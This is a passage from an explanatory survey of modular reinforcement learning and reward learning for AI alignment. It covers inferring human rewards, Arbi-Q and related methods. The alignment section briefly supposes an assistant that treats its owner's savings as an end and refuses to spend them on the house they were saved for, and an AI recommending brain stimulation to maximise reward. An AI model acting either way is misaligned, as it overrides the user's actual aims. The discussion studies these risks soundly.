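The fitted rewards also changed as the instructions would suggest, with obstacles counting for more when the students had to avoid them and targets when they had to collect them. The researchers could make this check because they knew something about what the students were trying to do, which Armstrong and Mindermann's observer does not. The values also carried over between tasks. When Zhang and colleagues combined the rewards from the path-and-obstacles and path-and-targets crossings, they got 0.18 for targets, −0.42 for obstacles and 0.41 for the path, almost the same as when the students did all three tasks. The values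 for objects the instructions did not mention were less stable.

The large advantage over the model without modules is weaker evidence about the brain than it looks. That model had to learn about every combination of path, targets and obstacles from three crossings, with about 100 data points each. Its failure shows that modules make rewards easier to estimate from little data, which helps the researcher whether or not the walker has modules. The sizes of the rewards added little accuracy. A model that used only 1, −1 or 0, depending on the instructions, did about as well in two conditions and was 2 or 3 degrees worse in the others.

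The better argument for modules in the walker is that their discount factors differ, since a standard single-reward agent discounts everything at the same rate. But the alternative models fixed all three discount factors at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.99, rather than fitting the best shared value to each student. The formula also treats obstacles oddly because it assumes that the walker heads straight for each object. An obstacle therefore lowers the value of walking towards it even when the walker could easily step around it later. A walker with one reward function and a habit of keeping clear of objects might behave in much the same way.

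Zhang and colleagues suggest that the values they estimated might reflect the brain's reward machinery, but they recorded no brain activity. They acknowledge that they chose the modules by hand and assumed that the walker adds up the modules' values. The instructions named the same three tasks as the modules, so the experiment cannot show how people would divide a walk into tasks without being told what they were.

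### Whether human reward is the right target

The walkers pursued blue spheres because someone had asked them to. Their reward for doing so differs from the innate signals that may have taught them to follow requests. This difference matters for Russell's proposal that AI systems should learn what people value and act on it. Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, points out that people value things in many ways, through their choices, beliefs, pleasures and rewards, and asks whether the reward function is what AI should learn.

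Butlin uses "reward function" to mean only the innate part, which covers food, sex, injury, illness and some social interactions. It excludes ice cream, books and particular friendships, because people have to learn to value them. The reward function is an attractive target because it describes a person's most fundamental values, from which they learn the others depending on their circumstances.

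It also means that inverse reinforcement learning, as Zhang and colleagues used it, does not find what Butlin is looking for, because it infers what people pursue now, which mixes innate values with acquired ones. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy warn in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions can similarly mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. For example, an assistant that learned to value its owner's savings for their own sake might refuse to spend them on the house the owner was saving for.

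Butlin judges a target by whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. He sees reasons for optimism. If social rewards require real friends and family, a high-reward life would contain good relationships, plenty of food and little physical suffering. It might lack knowledge and achievement, but some researchers think that progress in learning is itself rewarding. If so, a high-reward life would also involve acquiring knowledge and developing abilities.

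He also gives three reasons for pessimism. First, people generate their own reward signals, and if the agent is only the part of the brain that receives them, electrical stimulation could give it a life full of reward. Second, if reward is pleasure, a machine that simulated a delightful life would provide a great deal of it, although many philosophers judge that such a life would not be good. Third, people may not have a single reward function. Psychologists widely accept that people learn values through several systems, and if these use different reward functions, there is no unique one for AI to learn. Reinforcement learning may even be the wrong model of human values.

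The proposal could still work if a person has several reward functions, since an AI system could learn them all. It would then have to decide what to do when they conflict. It could copy how the person's brain settles such conflicts, but someone who always gives in to hunger at the expense of their health may not want an assistant to make the same choice for them.

Brain stimulation is a more serious objection, because an AI system that knew the reward function perfectly would still have a reason to recommend brain stimulation. De Font-Reaulx compares reward signals to signals from the eye, which help the brain estimate distance. On this view, artificial stimulation gives misleading evidence of value, like an optical illusion, and a rational person who knew its source would disregard it. This answers the objection for people but not for the proposal, because it implies that the AI system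 should aim at the value that the signals indicate, not the reward function. De Font-Reaulx also notes that learning can fail if the signals mislead consistently, as when sweetness stands in for healthy food. He defines the underlying value only by its role in the mind, and leaves open whether anything in the world makes people's estimates of it correct.

### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the broader assumption that AI systems should satisfy human preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a ranking of options omits what an AI system would need to judge a new case. For example, someone may prefer one film to another because it is more artistic, but a number for each film does not record that reason.

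Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model a decision in three stages. First, separate procedures evaluate the options, perhaps one for honesty and another for helpfulness. The second stage weighs these evaluations against each other where possible, leaving some options unranked. The third chooses an action. This resembles a modular agent with an arbitrator, but its parts use concepts to evaluate options instead of learning from their own rewards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that decisions alone provide enough information to recover those concepts, and suggest that language models could supply some of it from the way people use words.

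*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* concludes that learning a reward function from people is suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to make trade-offs between their values. Following a path while avoiding cubes is plausibly such a task. For a general assistant, the paper proposes norms that suit the assistant's role, which everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate and agree on. The paper is deliberately broad and does not claim to settle any of these points.

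*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) accepts that rewards may not be the best way to represent norms, but maintains that they can still encode any desired behaviour if they can depend on history. This claim concerns what rewards can express, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly ask whose judgements an AI system should follow, and about what. Their proposal still requires interpreting behaviour, because a good assistant has to work out what its user is trying to do. When the user has just made a mistake, the assistant faces a small-scale version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

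## How separate modules learn from separate rewards

Zhang and colleagues estimated rewards for modules that people may or may not have. An engineer who builds a modular agent instead writes a reward for each module. The modules then have to learn from those rewards while sharing one body, and no single module controls where that body goes.

### The rabbit and the wolf

*Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) describes a simulated rabbit on a 5 by 5 grid with one piece of food and one wolf. At each step the rabbit moves north, south, east or west. When it eats the food, a new piece appears elsewhere. When the wolf catches the rabbit, the rabbit reappears in a new location, so the task never ends.

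The rabbit has two modules. Find Food receives a reward of 1 when the rabbit eats and −0.1 at every other step, to represent growing hunger. Avoid Wolf receives −1 when the wolf catches the rabbit and 0.1 at every other step, to represent surviving a little longer.

A single learner has to distinguish every combination of positions for the rabbit, the food and the wolf. Each can be in any of 25 cells, so there are 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 states. Find Food needs only the positions of the rabbit and the food, and Avoid Wolf needs only those of the rabbit and the wolf, so each module has 25 × 25 = 625 states. With four actions, the single learner has 62,500 Q-values to estimate, while the two modules together have 5,000.

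The gap widens as more objects are added to the world. A second wolf would multiply the single learner's states by 25, to 390,625, but would add only one module of 625 states to the modular rabbit. If both wolves behave alike, their modules could share a table. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) did this for the ghosts in a simplified Pac-Man game in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*.

The rabbit can't go two ways at once. *How to Dynamically Merge Markov Decision Processes* describes the general problem that choosing an action for one subproblem usually limits the choices for the others. For example, a workshop can't assign the same machine to two jobs at the same time. The limit is strictest for the rabbit's modules, because both must share the same action.

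### Adding up the Q-values

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed a simple way to choose that action. Each module learns Q-values from its own reward and sends the arbitrator a Q-value for every available action. The arbitrator adds up the modules' values for each action and takes the action with the largest sum. Sprague and Ballard published a method called GM-Sarsa in the same year, which Simpkins and Isbell treat as equivalent. (GM stands for "greatest mass", meaning the largest total.)

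Suppose the food is to the east, with the wolf close to it, and the modules have these Q-values:

| Action | Find Food | Avoid Wolf | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| East | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| South | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| West | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The rabbit goes north, although east is best for Find Food and west is best for Avoid Wolf. If each module had output only its best action, the arbitrator would have had no basis for choosing north. Russell and Zimdars argue that their method has advantages over designs in which modules recommend actions, and finding compromises like this is an obvious one.

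After the step, each module applies the Sarsa rule to its own reward:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + η [rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a)]

Here a′ is the action that the arbitrator chooses next, whichever module favoured it. Find Food therefore also learns from steps where the rabbit runs away from the food. If the rabbit usually flees from a corner, Find Food's values for entering that corner will be low even when there is food in it.

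Sprague and Ballard describe earlier methods as finding the best policy for each goal separately and then merging the results. Policies that are each best in isolation may work badly together, so Sprague and Ballard instead look for policies that are good for the whole task.

### The single reward behind the sum

Suppose the rabbit takes a step on which it neither eats nor meets the wolf. Before the step, Find Food's Q-value for the action is 0.5 and Avoid Wolf's is 0.2. Their values for the next action are 0.7 and 0.1, and γ is 0.9. The two prediction errors are:

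- Find Food: −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.03
- Avoid Wolf: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.01

A single learner that started with the sums of the two modules' Q-values and received the sum of their rewards, which is 0, would have an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.02. This equals the sum of the modules' errors, so with the same learning rate, the single learner's Q-value would change by the same amount as the sum of the modules' Q-values.

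This is true of every step, because the Sarsa rule contains only additions and multiplications by shared constants. Adding up the rule over all the modules gives

ΣQᵢ(s, a) ← ΣQᵢ(s, a) + η [Σrᵢ + γ ΣQᵢ(s′, a′) − ΣQᵢ(s, a)],

which is the Sarsa rule for one agent with the reward Σrᵢ. If the two agents start with the same values, they make the same choices and learn the same things from them. Since a single Sarsa learner reaches the optimal policy under the usual conditions, so do the modules, and this is the result that Russell and Zimdars report. But the policy is optimal for the summed reward, so a designer who wrote two rewards has also specified a single one:

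| What happens in the step | Find Food | Avoid Wolf | Summed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The rabbit eats | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| The wolf catches the rabbit | −0.1 | −1 | −1.1 |
| Both | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Under this reward, one meal makes up for one death. Neither module's reward function shows this exchange rate, and a designer who wrote the two separately might never notice it. The survival bonus also cancels the hunger penalty. Simpkins and Isbell similarly observe that existing modular methods implicitly require a single reward for the whole agent, because a programmer can't choose one module's rewards without considering the scale of the others'.

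An agent of this kind also has the limits of adding up objectives with fixed weights, such as missing the balanced compromise between food and water. Adding up rewards doesn't create strict priorities either. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a low-priority task can still override a high-priority one if its rewards are large enough, so its method transforms the subtasks before adding their values.

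Conversely, *Locality Matters* (2021), a paper on teams of agents, notes that any reward can be split into parts whose Q-values add up to the original Q-value, if only by assigning the whole reward to the first part and zero to the rest. Splitting a reward is only useful if each part depends on much less information than the whole.

### When the equivalence breaks down

The modules must share a discount factor. Suppose a bramble patch gives an agent a meal worth 1 and a scratch worth −0.4 in the same step. The food module has a discount factor of 0.5 and the injury module 0.9. An agent that can enter the patch immediately values it at 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. With one step of delay, the value is 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.14, and with two it is 0.25 − 0.32 = −0.07. The agent will therefore enter the patch if it is nearby, but won't approach it from further away.

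A single-reward agent with one discount factor would find the patch worth entering from any distance, because discounting would shrink the 0.6 without changing its sign. The modular agent's reversal violates Bowling and colleagues' fifth condition on preferences, so no Markov reward can reproduce it. The model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to their walkers also had a different discount factor for each module, so it is not equivalent to a single-reward agent. Depending on the model's purpose, the reversal may be a realistic feature of animal behavior or a defect.

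The modules must also have enough information about the state, which is harder to arrange. Find Food's state doesn't include the wolf, but the wolf affects where the rabbit goes next. Suppose the food is two steps away. If the wolf is far off, the rabbit walks straight there and eats on the second step, which is worth 0.9, ignoring the small hunger penalties. If the wolf is in the way, the rabbit makes a detour and eats on the sixth step, which is worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Find Food's state is the same in both cases, so if they are equally common, it learns a value of about 0.75, which is wrong for both.

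Laroche and colleagues prove that if every module sees the full state and learns from the arbitrator's preferred next action, the modules together learn exactly as one agent would. But a rabbit with two such modules would have to estimate 125,000 Q-values, twice as many as a single learner. Showing each module only part of the state reduces that number, but the guarantee then no longer holds. The modules might not even settle on stable values, because each module's expected rewards change as the others learn and the arbitrator's choices shift. Russell and Zimdars claim only that their method allows much smaller state spaces "in some cases".

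In *Credit assignment in multiple goal embodied visuomotor behavior*, Rothkopf and Ballard (2010) set out conditions under which adding up the modules' separately learned values gives the optimal policy: the modules' states change independently, their rewards are independent, and each module controls its own actions. A robot whose wheels and arm serve two unrelated tasks would meet these conditions. A rabbit fails the last one because its modules share one body. For such agents, Rothkopf and Ballard settle for modules that don't interfere much with each other, or whose interference the agent can handle approximately.

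### The agent that never moves

The equivalence also requires Sarsa. A Q-learning module updates its values as if its own best action would come next, but the agent may take a different action. Suppose that in the next state one module assigns a value of 1 to going left and 0 to going right, while the other assigns 0 to left and 1 to right. Either action has a total value of 1, but each Q-learning module uses its own maximum of 1, so together they count 2. In general, the sum of the modules' separate maxima is at least as large as the maximum of their sum, and larger whenever no single action is best for every module. Russell and Zimdars call this the *illusion of control*.

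The illusion can stop an agent from doing anything. For example, an agent might start at the centre of a large grid, with one piece of fruit three cells away in each of the four directions. Each piece is worth 1 and has its own Q-learning module, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent can move one cell or stay where it is.

If the agent moves towards a piece of fruit, that piece is then two steps away and has a value of 0.9². The other three are four steps away, because the agent can't move diagonally, and have a value of 0.9⁴ each. If the agent stays, all four pieces are still three steps away and have a value of 0.9³ each.

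| Action | One piece of fruit | The other three | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.73 | 2.19 | 2.92 |
| Move towards that piece | 0.81 | 1.97 | 2.78 |

Staying has the higher score, so the agent stays. It faces the same choice at every step, so it never eats. Its estimate of 2.92 would be correct only if it could walk in all four directions at once. On the best route, the agent collects the fruit on steps 3, 9, 15 and 21, for a return of 0.81 + 0.43 + 0.23 + 0.12 = 1.59, while staying forever earns nothing.

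Laroche and colleagues call a state like this an *attractor*. They show that equal goals on all four sides create one whenever the discount factor is above 1/3. In their Pac-Man game, which has no action for staying still, a character next to a wall and equally far from three pieces of fruit would walk into the wall indefinitely if the discount factor was above 1/2.

Removing the option to stay doesn't solve the problem. If the agent is forced to move from the centre, it takes one step towards a piece of fruit. From there, going back scores 2.92 and going on scores only 2.67, so it walks back and forth. Random moves don't help much either, since the agent tends to return to the centre after each one. The problem differs from that of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't choose between two equally good options. A coin toss would break the donkey's tie, but the agent's estimates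 favour staying.

The goals don't have to be equally valuable. In another example from Laroche and colleagues, an agent can reach either of two goals in one step, which ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent waits forever unless one goal is worth at least nine times as much as the other.

A Q-learning rabbit can also be reckless. Avoid Wolf may assign only a small penalty to standing next to the wolf, because its values assume that the rabbit will run away at the next step. If Find Food then overrides Avoid Wolf, the rabbit stays in danger. This error is small when the penalty for being caught is large enough for Avoid Wolf to determine the action when the rabbit is in danger. In the Pac-Man game, the penalty for a ghost was 10 points and the reward for a piece of fruit was only 1, and Laroche and colleagues found that Q-learning modules controlled the character very well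 near ghosts.

### Preventing a stall

Agents with Q-learning modules don't always stall. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that adding up separately learned values can work well in practice, although the result isn't optimal. Laroche and colleagues prove that an agent has no attractors if no action is ever worse for any module than wasting one turn. This may be true when a scheduler divides resources among several jobs, since working on one job only delays the others. It isn't true of navigation, because a step away from a goal wastes two turns, one to take it and one to undo it.

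A low discount factor also prevents stalls. Laroche and colleagues prove that a discount factor of at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions, is enough if the agent can undo every move and no reward is negative. For four actions, the limit is 1/3. But a meal ten steps away then has a value of less than 0.0001, so the agent gives almost no weight to distant rewards. This was good enough in the Pac-Man game, where eating the nearest fruit first is a decent strategy, but it would work poorly in tasks where the agent has to travel far to reach a reward.

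Alternatively, every module can value actions as if all later moves would be random. The modules then share the same prediction of later moves, which removes the illusion of control, but the prediction is wrong, so they plan badly. A rabbit two cells from the wolf would treat a step towards the wolf as just as likely as a step away, so it would keep further from the wolf than it needs to.

The remaining option is for modules to learn from the arbitrator's choices, as in Q-decomposition. In the fruit example, modules that knew which pieces were left would learn that moving is worth 1.59. Waiting one step first is worth 0.9 × 1.59, or 1.43, so the agent would move. With partial information this method loses its guarantee, but at least each module is no longer trained as if it alone chose the actions. Laroche and colleagues also had success with a mixture, in which the fruit modules learned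 from the arbitrator's choices and the ghost modules used Q-learning. Modules that only learn to avoid something can't cause this kind of stall.

### Learning a share of one reward

Find Food and Avoid Wolf receive separate rewards because a programmer wrote a reward for each. Rothkopf and Ballard consider an agent that receives only one number at each step, G, the sum of its active modules' rewards. They think this is often more realistic for an animal. Each module then has to work out its share of G.

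In one of their simulations, a human figure walks along a path. It earns 0.8 for staying on the path, 1 for not hitting an obstacle and 4 for picking up litter. On a step where it does all three, the total reward G is 5.8, and any three rewards that add up to 5.8 would fit that total.

Each module keeps an estimate r̂ᵢ of its own reward for each state and action. It also knows the sum of the active modules' current estimates. After each step, it updates its estimate:

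r̂ᵢ ← (1 − β) r̂ᵢ + β (G − sum of the other active modules' estimates)

The second bracket is the reward minus the other modules' estimated shares, and β sets how far the module's own estimate moves towards that figure. If all three estimates start at 0 and β is 0.1, each rises to 0.58 after the first such step. If the same thing kept happening, all three would settle at about 1.93, which gives the right total but divides it wrongly among the modules.

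The method therefore depends on changing which modules are active. Suppose the litter module is inactive for a while. The other two receive a G of 1.8, but their estimates add up to 3.87, so both estimates fall. When the litter module returns, the three estimates add up to less than 5.8, so its estimate rises. After many different combinations of modules have been active, the estimates approach 0.8, 1 and 4, because no other values fit all the totals.

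The rabbit has no such changes, because Find Food and Avoid Wolf are always active together. Subtracting 0.1 from every reward of one and adding it to every reward of the other leaves every total the same, so no amount of experience would reveal the difference. With a discount factor of 0.9, a constant error of 0.1 per step changes a module's values by 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, as much as a meal. The shift is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the rabbit's choices as long as the two modules stay together. But if one of them later joins a different module, it has to relearn its estimates because they no longer match the totals.

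Rothkopf and Ballard also tested the method on a grid like the rabbit's, where each episode had three kinds of food drawn from 15 and one predator drawn from five. The estimates approached the true rewards when β was between 0.01 and 0.2, but did not within the simulation when β was 0.5. Another drawback of a fixed β is that a module with a good estimate can lose it when it works alongside modules that have just started learning. The researchers therefore tried dividing the correction among the modules in proportion to each one's uncertainty, and this version learned faster.

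This shows that a brain could have modules with their own learned rewards even if it broadcasts only one reward signal. In the model of dopamine neurons by Daw and his colleagues, every neuron receives an equal share of the reward, whereas Rothkopf and Ballard's modules learn unequal shares. But the method makes a demanding assumption, that picking up litter stops adding to G when the litter module is inactive, so whatever produces G needs information about which goals the agent is currently pursuing. In the simulations, the researchers supplied the correct total for each combination of active modules. The method also starts from a reward for the whole agent, which an engineer might have chosen a modular design to avoid.

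Neural networks can learn a similar division without estimating separate rewards. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) describes two agents that earn 3 points for their team when either picks up an object and 5 when either returns one. The network learns one Q-function for each agent, and only the sum of the Q-functions has to predict the team's rewards. After training, each agent's Q-function mostly predicted the points that agent earned. These agents control separate bodies, so they need no arbitrator.

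*Composing Task Knowledge with Modular Successor Feature Approximators* (Carvalho, Filos and colleagues, 2023) applies a related idea to a single agent. Its example is a household robot that has learned to clear dirty dishes and to clean up spills, and then finds both on one table. The modules learn features of the world whose weighted sum predicts the reward. The weights describe the current task, so the agent can change them to combine what it has learned in new ways. To avoid the illusion of control, each module learns from a next action that all the modules choose together. The designer no longer has to decide what to reward each module for, but still has to provide a reward for every training task.

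### Modules at once and subtasks in turn

*Hierarchical reinforcement learning* also divides a task into parts, but the parts take turns. Sutton, Precup and Singh extend the idea of an action to include *options*, which are policies that an agent follows for a period of time, such as picking up an object or travelling to a distant city. In Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, managers set tasks for sub-managers, which learn to carry out whatever command they are given. Neither of the rabbit's modules commands the other, and both are active at every step.

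Both approaches can express a total reward as a sum, but they divide it differently. Suppose the rabbit walks for two steps and eats on the third, without meeting the wolf:

| Reward | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find Food | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Avoid Wolf | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Without discounting, the whole episode is worth 1.1. Modular reinforcement learning divides the table by rows, into finding food (0.8) and avoiding the wolf (0.3). A hierarchy divides the table by columns, into subtasks such as walking to the food (0) and eating it (1.1).

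The best-known division by columns is MAXQ, which Dietterich (1999) introduced in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. *A compact, hierarchical Q-function decomposition* (2012) explains that MAXQ estimates the value of starting a subtask by adding the reward the agent expects while the subtask runs to the reward it expects afterwards, counted only until the larger task that called the subtask is complete.

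This can lead to a mistake much like the illusion of control. If a robot's task is to leave a room, it will use the nearer door, even if its next errand is outside the other one. Adding the value of what happens after the exit would correct this, but that value can depend on the rest of the robot's day and may be very hard to learn. Ignoring what comes later keeps the learning problem small for a subtask in a hierarchy, just as ignoring the other modules' current goals does for a module.

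A hierarchy suits tasks with natural stages, such as fetching a cup and then filling it. It suits the rabbit less well, because the rabbit can't finish avoiding the wolf before it starts looking for food. An agent could also use both methods, with a hierarchy to select the active goals and modules to pursue them at the same time. Rothkopf and Ballard's walker does a simple version of this, since its set of active modules stays fixed for an episode and then changes.

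## How conflicts between modules are settled

When modules prefer different actions, the arbitrator has to decide between them. Adding up their Q-values, as Russell and Zimdars proposed, makes sense only if a Q-value of 0.5 means the same thing in every module. Programmers who write their modules separately have no reason to use the same scale.

### Why adding Q-values needs a common scale

Suppose the rabbit can go north or south, and its modules have these Q-values:

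| Action | Find Food | Avoid Wolf | Sum | Avoid Wolf × 10 | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| South | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 5.0 | 5.2 |

At first the rabbit goes north. If a programmer multiplies Avoid Wolf's rewards by 10, that module's Q-values for the same behaviour also grow tenfold, and the rabbit goes south, even though Find Food still ranks north first and Avoid Wolf still ranks south first. Any factor above 1.75 changes the choice.

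A mismatch in the other direction, where Find Food's rewards are too large, can kill the rabbit. In *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, Simpkins (2017) puts a wolf in the cell to the rabbit's right and food in the cell beyond it. When the modules' rewards are comparable, going left scores 1.57 and going right scores 0.4, so the rabbit runs away. When Find Food's rewards are multiplied by 10, left scores 7.15 and right scores 7.6, so the rabbit walks into the wolf.

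Someone who writes both modules can adjust one to suit the other. Simpkins and Isbell point out that a single team had built each earlier modular agent, including programs for scheduling maintenance in the petroleum industry and for planning interactive stories, so the modules in each agent already had comparable rewards. They want programmers to be able to reuse a stranger's module unchanged, like any other software component.

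An arbitrator could try to remove the mismatch by rescaling each module's values so that its best action scores 1 and its worst 0. In the example, north and south then tie at 1 each, and an action the rabbit never takes can break the tie. Suppose the rabbit can also go west, to which Find Food assigns −0.5 and Avoid Wolf 0.1. Find Food's values then run from −0.5 to 0.9, which puts south halfway up its range, and south beats north by 1.5 to 1. If Find Food instead assigns west 0.2 and Avoid Wolf assigns it −0.3, north beats south by 1.5 to 1. Rescaling also gives a module whose values barely differ between actions as much influence as one for which the choice decides whether the rabbit survives.

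### Five conditions that cannot all hold

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, showed that such difficulties are unavoidable if the arbitrator has nothing to go on except the modules' preferences. Simpkins and Isbell list the five properties that an ideal arbitrator would have:

- *Universality*: it can handle any set of modules, however much they disagree.
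- *Unanimity*: if every module prefers the same action, the agent takes that action.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the choice between two actions does not depend on how the modules value a third.
- *Scale invariance*: changing the scale of one module's Q-values does not affect the choice.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no module gets its way all the time.

With three or more actions, no arbitrator can have all five properties. This follows from a voting theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no rule can combine voters' rankings of three or more candidates into a group ranking while meeting a similar list of conditions. Here the modules are the voters and the actions are the candidates. Q-values contain more information than rankings, but scale invariance stops the arbitrator from using the extra information to compare modules.

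Majority voting shows how the trouble arises. Suppose the rabbit also has a Find Water module, and the three modules rank three actions like this:

| Module | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find Food | North | East | South |
| Avoid Wolf | East | South | North |
| Find Water | South | North | East |

Two of the three modules prefer north to east, two prefer east to south, and two prefer south to north. Whichever action the rabbit takes, a majority of the modules prefer another, which can't happen when there are only two actions.

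The theorem holds only if "scale" includes the zero point. If it meant only multiplication, an arbitrator whose modules had positive Q-values could multiply the values together. In the first example, north would score 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and south 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and multiplying Avoid Wolf's values by 10 would leave south ahead. But adding 1 to all of Avoid Wolf's values changes the products to 0.99 and 0.30, so the rabbit goes north. A sum has the opposite weakness, since multiplying one module's values can change the chosen action but adding a constant to them cannot.

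Every practical method must violate at least one of the conditions. Adding up Q-values violates scale invariance, rescaling them first violates independence, and majority voting violates universality because it produces no winner when preferences form a cycle. A modular agent can still behave well, but modules with unrelated scales do not contain enough information to settle their conflicts. For example, nothing in them indicates how much a meal matters compared with an escape, so the designer has to supply that information.

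### Competing by how much each module would lose

Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, supplies it through the sizes of the modules' rewards. His method has no central arbitrator that analyses the modules. Each module i keeps a weight Wᵢ(s) for every state and proposes its own best action, aᵢ. The agent carries out the proposal with the largest weight. All the modules then update their Q-values by Q-learning, and each module whose proposal lost also updates its weight:

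Wᵢ(s) ← (1 − η) Wᵢ(s) + η [Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) − (rᵢ + γ maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s′, a′))]

The first term in the square brackets is the return the module predicted from its own action. The second is its estimate of the return after the action the agent took instead. The weight therefore approaches the module's average loss when the agent takes a different action.

In the earlier example with four directions, Find Food's best action was east, with a value of 0.8, and its value for west was 0.3. Avoid Wolf's best action was west, with a value of 0.7, and its value for east was −0.4. Suppose both weights start at 0 and the rabbit first goes east. Avoid Wolf loses 0.7 − (−0.4) = 1.1, so its weight rises towards 1.1 and it takes control. Find Food now loses 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 each time. Its weight never rises above 0.5, so Avoid Wolf keeps control of that state and the rabbit goes west.

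Summing the Q-values would have sent the rabbit north, at a loss of only 0.2 to each module. W-learning can't choose north because neither module proposes it. When there are two modules and two actions, no compromise action exists, and W-learning makes the same choice as the sum.

The winning module does not update its weight. If it did, its weight would fall towards zero, since it loses nothing while in control. Another module would then overtake it, and control would keep switching between modules.

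Humphrys also considers simpler weights, such as the difference between a module's best and worst Q-values in a state. These don't account for what the other modules propose. A module may have a lot at stake in a state but no need to compete, because the module in control happens to choose an action that suits it almost perfectly. Learned weights account for this, even though the modules have no information about each other. Simpkins describes a later method by Zhang, Song and Ballard that lets the module whose Q-values vary most across actions choose the action, which also depends on the modules' Q-values having comparable scales.

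Marvin Minsky described a risk of switching control from state to state. A hungry and thirsty animal lives between food in the north and water in the south. It walks north and eats a little, but then thirst becomes more urgent, so it sets off south before it is full. It is starving again before it arrives. Humphrys replies that weights learned from Q-values can prevent this. When no water is in sight, discounting has already made the distant drink less valuable, so one step in the wrong direction reduces the water module's expected reward only slightly. The module's weight therefore stays low, and the animal can finish its meal. This remedy is plausible but not guaranteed, because it depends on the discount factor and the distances involved.

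Humphrys sketches a proof that the competition in each state ends. A module takes control only when its loss exceeds the current winner's weight, so the winning weight rises with each change of control. It can't rise forever, because there are only as many possible losses as there are pairs of modules. But the result can depend on which module started in control. In one of Humphrys's examples, module A loses 3 when the agent obeys B, B loses 9 when it obeys C, and no other combination causes a loss. If A starts in control, it stays there. If C starts, B takes over with a weight of 9 and keeps control, because A's loss is only 3.

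| First in control | What happens next | Final winner | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A's weight rises to 3 and A takes over | A | None |
| C | B's weight rises to 9 and B takes over | B | A loses 3 |

The second result is worse for A and no better for B or C. B keeps control because of its loss under C, although it would lose nothing under A.

W-learning also has a form of the illusion of control. The update assumes that a module's preferred actions will be taken from the next step onwards, so it measures only the reward lost by being overruled once. A module that is overruled at every step of a long walk may lose much more reward than its weight indicates.

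Humphrys deliberately gives up the condition of scale invariance. A module with rewards of 1 and −1 wins more states than one with the same logic and rewards of 0.1 and −0.1. He considers this an advantage, because a designer can create a strong predator-avoiding module with a penalty of 10 or a weak one with a penalty of 0.1.

The designer still has to find the right sizes. Humphrys does this with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It creates simulated robots whose modules have different reward functions, lets each robot learn, and tests how well it collects food for its nest and avoids predators. It then uses the best robots' reward functions, with some random changes, to create the next generation. No module learns from the test score, but the search still needs an overall objective because it compares whole robots.

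### Learning which module to obey

Lin published a different design in 1993, in which the robot learns which module to obey in each state. Humphrys objected that it needs a reward for the whole robot. Rewarding the completion of the overall task is easy enough, but rewards along the way may be as hard to design as they are for a single learner.

Simpkins and Isbell accept that cost in *Arbi-Q*, which has much the same structure. They took up a suggestion by Bhat and colleagues that a special module should act as a "benevolent dictator". In Arbi-Q this is an arbitrator that is itself a reinforcement learner, and its actions are the modules it can choose. At each step:

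1. The arbitrator chooses a module, usually the one with the highest value in the current state and sometimes one at random.
2. That module chooses an action in the same way, from its own Q-values.
3. The agent takes the action.
4. The arbitrator updates its value for having chosen that module, using its own reward.
5. Every module updates its Q-value for the action, using its own reward.

If C(s, m) is the arbitrator's value for obeying module m in state s, R is the arbitrator's reward, and m′ is the module it chooses next, step 4 is the Sarsa rule with modules in place of actions:

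C(s, m) ← C(s, m) + η [R + γ C(s′, m′) − C(s, m)]

The rabbit's arbitrator receives 0 when the wolf catches the rabbit, 1 when the rabbit eats, and 0.5 at any other step. Simpkins shows how this helps by returning to the example with the wolf on the rabbit's right. With one step of lookahead and a discount factor of 0.9, following Find Food is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5, because the wolf catches the rabbit. Following Avoid Wolf is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. The calculation doesn't use Find Food's own Q-values, so multiplying them by 10 makes no difference.

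### The test with rewards ten times larger

Simpkins and Isbell compared Arbi-Q with GM-Sarsa, which adds up the modules' Q-values. They first tested both methods with the original modules, then multiplied Avoid Wolf's rewards by 10, as if another programmer had written that module. They paused learning 100 times in each run and measured the average score per step over 1,000 episodes. The score matched the arbitrator's reward: 0 for meeting the wolf, 1 for food and 0.5 otherwise.

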